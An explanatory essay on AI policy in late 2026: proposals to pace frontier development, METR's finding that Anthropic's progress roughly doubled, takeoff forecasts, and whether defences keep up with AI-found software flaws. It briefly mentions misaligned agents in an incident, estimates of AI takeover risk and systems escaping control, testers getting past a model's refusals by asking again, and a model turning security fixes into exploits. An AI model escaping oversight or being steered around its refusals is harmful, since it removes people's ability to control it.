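Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capability grows, short of a full stop. Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

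The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They reasoned that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world currently has no means of coordinating a slowdown.

Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps:

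1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

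His November essay, which Parekh summarizes, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training and release. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. A developer whose model was significantly more capable would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

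Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Amodei said the period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 2026). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

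If a developer takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is the best-known critic. He called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI*, 2026). In September he had argued that product liability, instead of a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

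Critics who favor regulation share some of his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes rules on AI but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

The concern about regulatory capture has some merit, because a slowdown could preserve the leader's position and large companies can afford compliance costs more easily than small ones. But the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and its waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest new model. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by setting the thresholds themselves and choosing evaluators whom the companies do not pay.

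Liability deters a company only up to the value of what the company can lose, and Amodei puts the possible damage from a hijacked internet at hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

Pacing depends most heavily on rivals slowing down too. If they don't, a careful developer loses its lead while others keep advancing the frontier. OpenAI's argument about unused chips raises another problem, which is that limiting research but not chip production could lead to a sudden jump later. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but are less sure how much it will speed up AI development or how severe the risks are, and they conclude that governments should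 start preparing.

### Working first on what cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an objection to most preparation. According to this objection, people should work only on alignment, because nothing else we prepare will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve our other problems for us.

They accept this for some problems. A scientist who searches for new drugs by hand today gains only the few years before AI does the job far better. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But they identify three situations in which waiting is a mistake.

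Some problems arise before AI can help with them. AI might damage public debate, or help a small group take power, well before any AI system could manage these dangers competently. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if that group controlled it.

Other problems can be solved only early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Agreements to share power also need to come before anyone knows who will win, because the winner will have no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first 20% is worth more to them than each later 20%.

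Early work can also change how soon AI helps, whom it helps and what advice it gives. Civil servants in sensitive posts often cannot use the best models, and changing procurement rules and training staff takes time. Developers can decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter politicians and whether it should refuse to help someone seize power.

This strategy depends on early arrangements surviving the changes they are meant to govern. A deal between two countries helps only if the one that falls behind can still enforce it, since the one with superintelligence might ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the following century. General improvements, such as better-informed officials, are therefore safer than detailed rules for technologies that don't exist yet.

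### How the best strategy changes with the situation

The research group Convergence Analysis compared three broader strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules help responsible developers stay ahead and use their AI to defend everyone. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies speeds up AI development to gain a dominant position, perhaps by nationalizing AI companies. In a global moratorium, countries jointly stop or slow the training of models above a certain capability.

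The comparison ranks these by how hard alignment is and how long it will take to build AI that can fully replace a remote worker.

| Time until such AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Stronger cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
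| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Ordinary regulation and research have time to work if AI is decades away. If it is only a few years away, cooperation may come too late, and a single strong power might be better able to contain misuse. If alignment is very hard, it does not matter who builds the AI first, because nobody could control it. For extremely short timelines, such as 2027, a moratorium compares best even if alignment is fairly easy.

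The rankings are judgments, based on the assumptions that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts with no preference among them. Cooperative development is the default in this comparison because it carries the fewest risks of its own and governments can abandon it for either alternative. Strategic advantage is much harder to reverse once it has destroyed trust. It could also provoke rivals to sabotage the leading project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

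The comparison assumes that short timelines usually go with fast takeoffs, but a gradual takeoff could also begin soon. If AI could replace remote workers within five years but took several more years to far surpass them, there would be more time for cooperation than the top row of the table suggests.

### First steps and common ground

| Strategy | What it would fund or legislate first |
|---|---|
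| Iterative deployment | Staged releases, with independent audits before each one |
| Resilience | Security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of DNA orders |
| Pacing | Embedded evaluators, and a wait before new models help build their successors |
| Early work | Agreements on sharing power and governing space, and secure AI tools and training for officials |

All four strategies assume that AI will keep improving and support independent checks on what developers build. In a 2023 essay, OpenAI called for independent audits and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides of their debate accept transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want ways to verify that models follow their published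 specifications, partly because this would make treaties easier.

Amodei disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about what should happen when a check finds a serious danger in a model. Amodei would let the government block the model. Kapoor and Narayanan see value in evaluations before release that give defenders time to prepare, but they fear that a power to license models would keep expanding.

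## How fast AI is advancing in late 2026

The time available for any of these strategies depends on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. Until autumn 2026, outsiders relied almost entirely on AI companies' own accounts of this. Then Anthropic let the evaluation group METR study the question from inside the company. METR's findings of 5 November led several well-known forecasters to expect superhuman AI much sooner.

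### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR called the access unprecedented, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

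The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

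The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Whether progress jumped once or sped up also matters, because a single jump, such as one from training a much larger model, may not repeat, while a faster trend may continue. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, also fits the data well if progress afterwards runs at 1.63 times the old rate. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that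 someone who looked only at released models could still defend that explanation. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, so the public could not have seen it at the time.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

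METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

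An earlier case shows how much outside readers can miss this way. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, "just under two" would have alarmed people more than "not yet two", especially since Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling.

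The doubling is therefore a credible estimate by a competent outsider, but the public evidence for its exact size is weak. The share due to AI is less certain, because METR's reasoning on that point is redacted.

### What a doubling implies about research labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in two steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

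The first step is to separate the contribution of training compute from that of better algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If progress doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their old rate. If algorithms had instead contributed two units for every one from compute, they would have to rise from two units to five, or 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as reasonable and widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

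The second step asks how much more research labour this would take. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not bring a proportional increase in discoveries. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

*rate of algorithmic gains* = *A* · *L*^*a* · *K*^(1−*a*)

Here *L* is research labour, *K* is computing power for experiments, *A* is a constant and *a* is the weight of labour. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so *a* is ½ and the rate grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She therefore estimates that AI must be speeding up research labour 4 to 9 times.

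She thinks the speed-up today may be about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and each new gain then takes more work. A speed-up of 10 is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. It is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, which would spend much of its time coordinating.

The result depends heavily on the size of the overall acceleration. The table repeats both steps for smaller accelerations, again assuming that compute used to contribute between 50% and 100% as much as algorithms.

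| Overall progress speeds up by | Algorithmic gains speed up by | Research labour speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR's figure with all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |

The result depends just as much on *a*, the weight given to labour. If *a* were ⅔, doubling or tripling the rate of algorithmic gains would take only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. If it were ⅓, it would take 8 to 27 times. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If researchers could only wait for experiments to finish, no amount of extra labour would triple the rate. Finally, the calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old pace. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more of it, less of the acceleration would have to come from AI.

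Other evidence suggests a large speed-up, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

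Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration could compound. Simply extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that would help answer this, but METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

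### Where agents still need people

Public models are improving quickly too. Since 2024, the length of software task that leading agents can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cited in Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). It now grows 8 to 16 times a year, much faster than the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months. Kinniment and her colleagues at METR also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

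Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that is easy to check. The tests in which expert reviewers rejected agents' papers are an exception. They are part of CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research, where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of recursive self-improvement miss this gap because they use checkable tasks.

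AI's recent success in mathematics does not refute them. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. The proof took great ability, but a computer can check it, and someone else had posed the problem.

It is harder to tell how much of AI research can be checked, like a proof, and how much depends on judgment, like a paper. A developer that wants a model to learn more from the same computing power can measure whether a change worked. Agents could therefore greatly speed up such work even if reviewers still reject the papers they write. But somebody has to decide which changes are worth an expensive test, and small experiments can mislead people about what will work at full scale.

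Slow progress in this kind of judgment, which forecasters call research taste, could delay a takeoff even after AI does nearly all the coding. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time writing code and running experiments and 20% deciding what to try. If AI made the coding and experiments instantaneous but didn't speed up the decisions, research would go five times faster and then stop accelerating. To make research ten times faster, AI would also have to halve the time people spend on those decisions. In this model, the date of takeoff depends mainly on how fast AI's judgment improves.

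CRUX is some evidence that judgment lags, though its first tests predate the newest models. If the tenfold labour speed-up Cotra infers is real, it is evidence against this.

### Forecasts after the assessment

Forecasters use similar words for different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The earlier one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI. The later one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. It meets the definition of AGI and comes close to superintelligence.

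Before November, the group thought its own scenario had been too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

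After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development.

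Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling may contain mistakes.

Paul Christiano's new forecast is notable because he had long argued for a slow takeoff. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In an interview, he said that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The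 takeover risk is lower because a system able to take over might not try, or might fail.

The takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's doubling test if superintelligence arrived within a year, while the world economy was still growing slowly, and output then doubled in a single year.

Others still expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens this century, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), according to the institute's *Experts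 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year without a slowdown |
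| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel, April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

Timing explains some of the gap of more than two decades, because the panel answered months before METR published. Panel members may also expect bottlenecks that the other forecasters dismiss. Different definitions do not explain the gap. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals, not the best, so it is, if anything, easier to reach than the AI Futures Project's second one.

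A past forecasting error gives some reason to discount the most distant predicted dates. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But mathematics has checkable answers, so the same forecasters could still be right about occupations that depend on judgment. Mowshowitz had expected a speed-up and changed his view little. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

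### Planning for one or two years

Forecasts differ so much that a government cannot plan for only one date. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case events take longer. A strategy for a gradual takeoff provides that fallback, but it has to begin with the parts that work within a year to avoid the first problem.

Reporting and investigating incidents would still be useful. Developers already keep records of how their agents behave, and METR needed only eleven weeks to produce findings that changed expert opinion. Governments could ask for similar assessments at every frontier developer and let cleared officials read the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for that evidence.

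To control the spread of dangerous capabilities, a handful of companies could quickly improve the security of their model weights and research secrets. Christiano wants them to stop improving algorithms until they have done so, because otherwise a rival could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. Protecting every hospital and power company would take much longer, and most of that work would come too late.

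Most new institutions would also open too late. Legislators could instead give an existing agency the power to halt training or internal use when a developer crosses a stated threshold. The agency could revise the thresholds later if the takeoff turned out to be slow.

Building shared understanding would have to start with the few hundred people who could order a slowdown, since public opinion rarely shifts in a year. People would have little time to grow complacent by getting used to each small step, but they might still become complacent if the most capable systems stayed inside the companies and they saw no steps. Officials can guard against this by deciding now which measurements they would act on.

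Lifland and colleagues calculate that even if progress only continues at its recent rate, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027, so restoring confidence in a gradual path would take more than an end to acceleration. Stronger evidence would be a new METR assessment that found progress falling back towards its old rate even as Anthropic's researchers used AI more and more. That would suggest that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can make up for it. Confidence in a gradual path would also grow if reviewers in repeated CRUX tests kept rejecting papers from much stronger agents, since that would suggest that research judgment is not improving along with coding.

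Anyone reading such results would need to know why progress had slowed, because a slowdown that companies chose could end as soon as they changed their minds, while one caused by a shortage of good ideas would probably last longer. Anthropic has already delayed one training run and adopted a short waiting period before it uses new models to help build their successors.

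## How AI spreads and whether defences keep up

The acceleration METR measured took place inside one company. How much time everyone else has to prepare also depends on how quickly AI spreads. In late 2026, anyone can download models as capable as the best public models were a few months earlier, but most firms, hospitals and volunteer programmers change much more slowly.

### Why leaders stay ahead while AI spreads

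Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to chips that do more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less of it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the necessary computation about every nine months. Together these trends cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which roughly matches the fall in the classifier's training cost.

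Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can move on to new capabilities.

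Suppose that a dollar buys four times as much effective training compute each year, and that a model able to find serious flaws in banking software costs $1 billion to train in year 0. A large laboratory spends $1 billion on each model, a medium-sized company $62.5 million and a university group $1 million. The last three columns show each developer's effective compute as a multiple of what the capability requires.

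| Year | Cost of the capability | Laboratory | Company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 2 | $62.5 million | 16 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 5 | about $1 million | 1,024 | 64 | 1 |

The company gets the capability after two years and the university group after five. By then the laboratory has about a thousand times the compute the capability needs and has probably found other capabilities that nobody else can afford. In reality the leaders also raise their spending, which widens the gap.

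Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, which lets developers behind the leaders catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them very little. This matters for misuse because an attacker with a model that is good enough for the job gains little from a better one.

Followers can also skip the training cost. If any developer publishes a model's weights, the university group has the capability that day. Anyone who steals the weights also avoids this cost. The timing of open-weight releases is therefore a better guide than training cost to how fast dangerous capabilities spread.

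### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner separates policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so a regulator can keep track of the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But any fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper until too many people have it to monitor. She therefore rejects permanent containment, as Kapoor and Narayanan do.

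She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can recognize dangers earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes the capability and its spread as given, and sorts the preparations by where they interrupt the path from use to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence keeps an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if one succeeds. In the table, the cyberattack examples come from that paper, and the pathogen examples are Toner's proposals sorted into the same scheme.

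| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute across borders | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | AI-assisted security tools, networks for sharing warnings | Vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens |
| Remedy | Backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation | Disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, fast vaccine production |

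Toner acknowledges that this might not work. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### How long the buffer lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates the buffer for general ability by counting the days between the first time a public closed model matched each major open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

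By 3 December these figures had grown to 93 and 177 days because time had passed. The lag at release is the better estimate of the buffer because it counts the days between the day a capability became public and the day anyone could download a model that had it. This lag shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

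The buffer for hacking seems longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi, but it has been shrinking. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the model 4 months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

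AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them, so the tests do not show that these models could break into a well-defended company. But a long attempt cost only about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach that level between August and November 2026. AISI warns that the past lag does not predict whether they will. Still, defenders who planned on having a year from April took a large risk.

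Developers may also have had each capability in private before the public could use it. This head start lengthens the buffer only if they warn outsiders or give defenders early access.

### Wide use and small effects

A buffer of a few months helps only organizations that can change that quickly, and adoption figures suggest that most change slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The employee figure can be higher than the business figure partly because large firms employ many people but count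 only once in a survey of businesses.

Effects on company results are smaller. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

Light use explains part of this. If the 16% who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their working time and nobody else saved any, the workforce as a whole would save 1.6%, which would be hard to notice in company accounts. Saved time adds to profit only if the firm uses it to produce more or pays for fewer hours, and either usually means reorganizing the work. Competition can then force firms to pass the gain on to customers as lower prices.

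Slow adoption also weakens defence. A criminal group can switch to a new model in a day because, unlike a hospital, it has no auditors to satisfy and no patients who depend on old equipment.

### Software flaws as a test of adaptation

Software security is the best-observed test of whether defences keep up, because AI has become very good at finding flaws and public catalogues record much of what happens next. The main catalogue gives each published flaw a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. One tracking site counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 by 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The security company VulnCheck, which counted slightly more, attributes most of the surge to AI. Some of the increase comes from VulnCheck and another large cataloguer adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability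 discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

Software flaws are being found faster than they are being fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the people who maintain open-source projects and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

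| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share fixed doubled in a little over five months, but the backlog tripled.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate, with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes much of the difference to definitions. Anthropic had not yet reported most of the 37,966 findings to anyone who could fix them. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the comparison. The fairest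 figure is probably the 12%, though it leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products.

Too few people can check and repair the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic says that human review limits its pace. Some projects agreed to receive unchecked reports, which left the checking to their maintainers. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Many maintainers are unpaid. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes how the security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped work for almost three weeks in September and October so that its volunteers could rest. No emergency came up, although September was still a record month for published flaws.

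Organizations with paid engineers do better. Mozilla's staff connected Anthropic's models to their existing testing system and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser. With enough staff, defenders can use the same models to get ahead of attackers.

Attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the software flaws that AI finds. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all published flaws, a share that has stayed steady. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives an earlier VulnCheck count for 2025 of 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000.

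If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, 48,000 flaws give about 670 exploited ones and 100,000 give 1,400. Google's researchers count far fewer cases but also see a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. These figures exclude attacks that nobody has detected yet.

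Attackers have also become faster. The average time they take to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future quoted in Carrier Management (2026). Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, which reveals the flaw that an update repairs. Epoch AI tested this method in October by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

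A published fix can therefore increase the danger for anyone who has not installed it. A programmer can write a fix in a day, but it protects a hospital or a household only after they update their machines. On this evidence, defenders have avoided the disaster many people feared when AI became good at finding flaws, but their backlog is growing and they have less time to install each fix.

### What carries over to biology

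In other fields too, when AI speeds up discovery, work will probably pile up at the next step that needs people. In medicine, AI might propose treatments much faster than hospitals can test them on patients, so a plan to defend against engineered diseases should include money for trials and factories as well as for better models.

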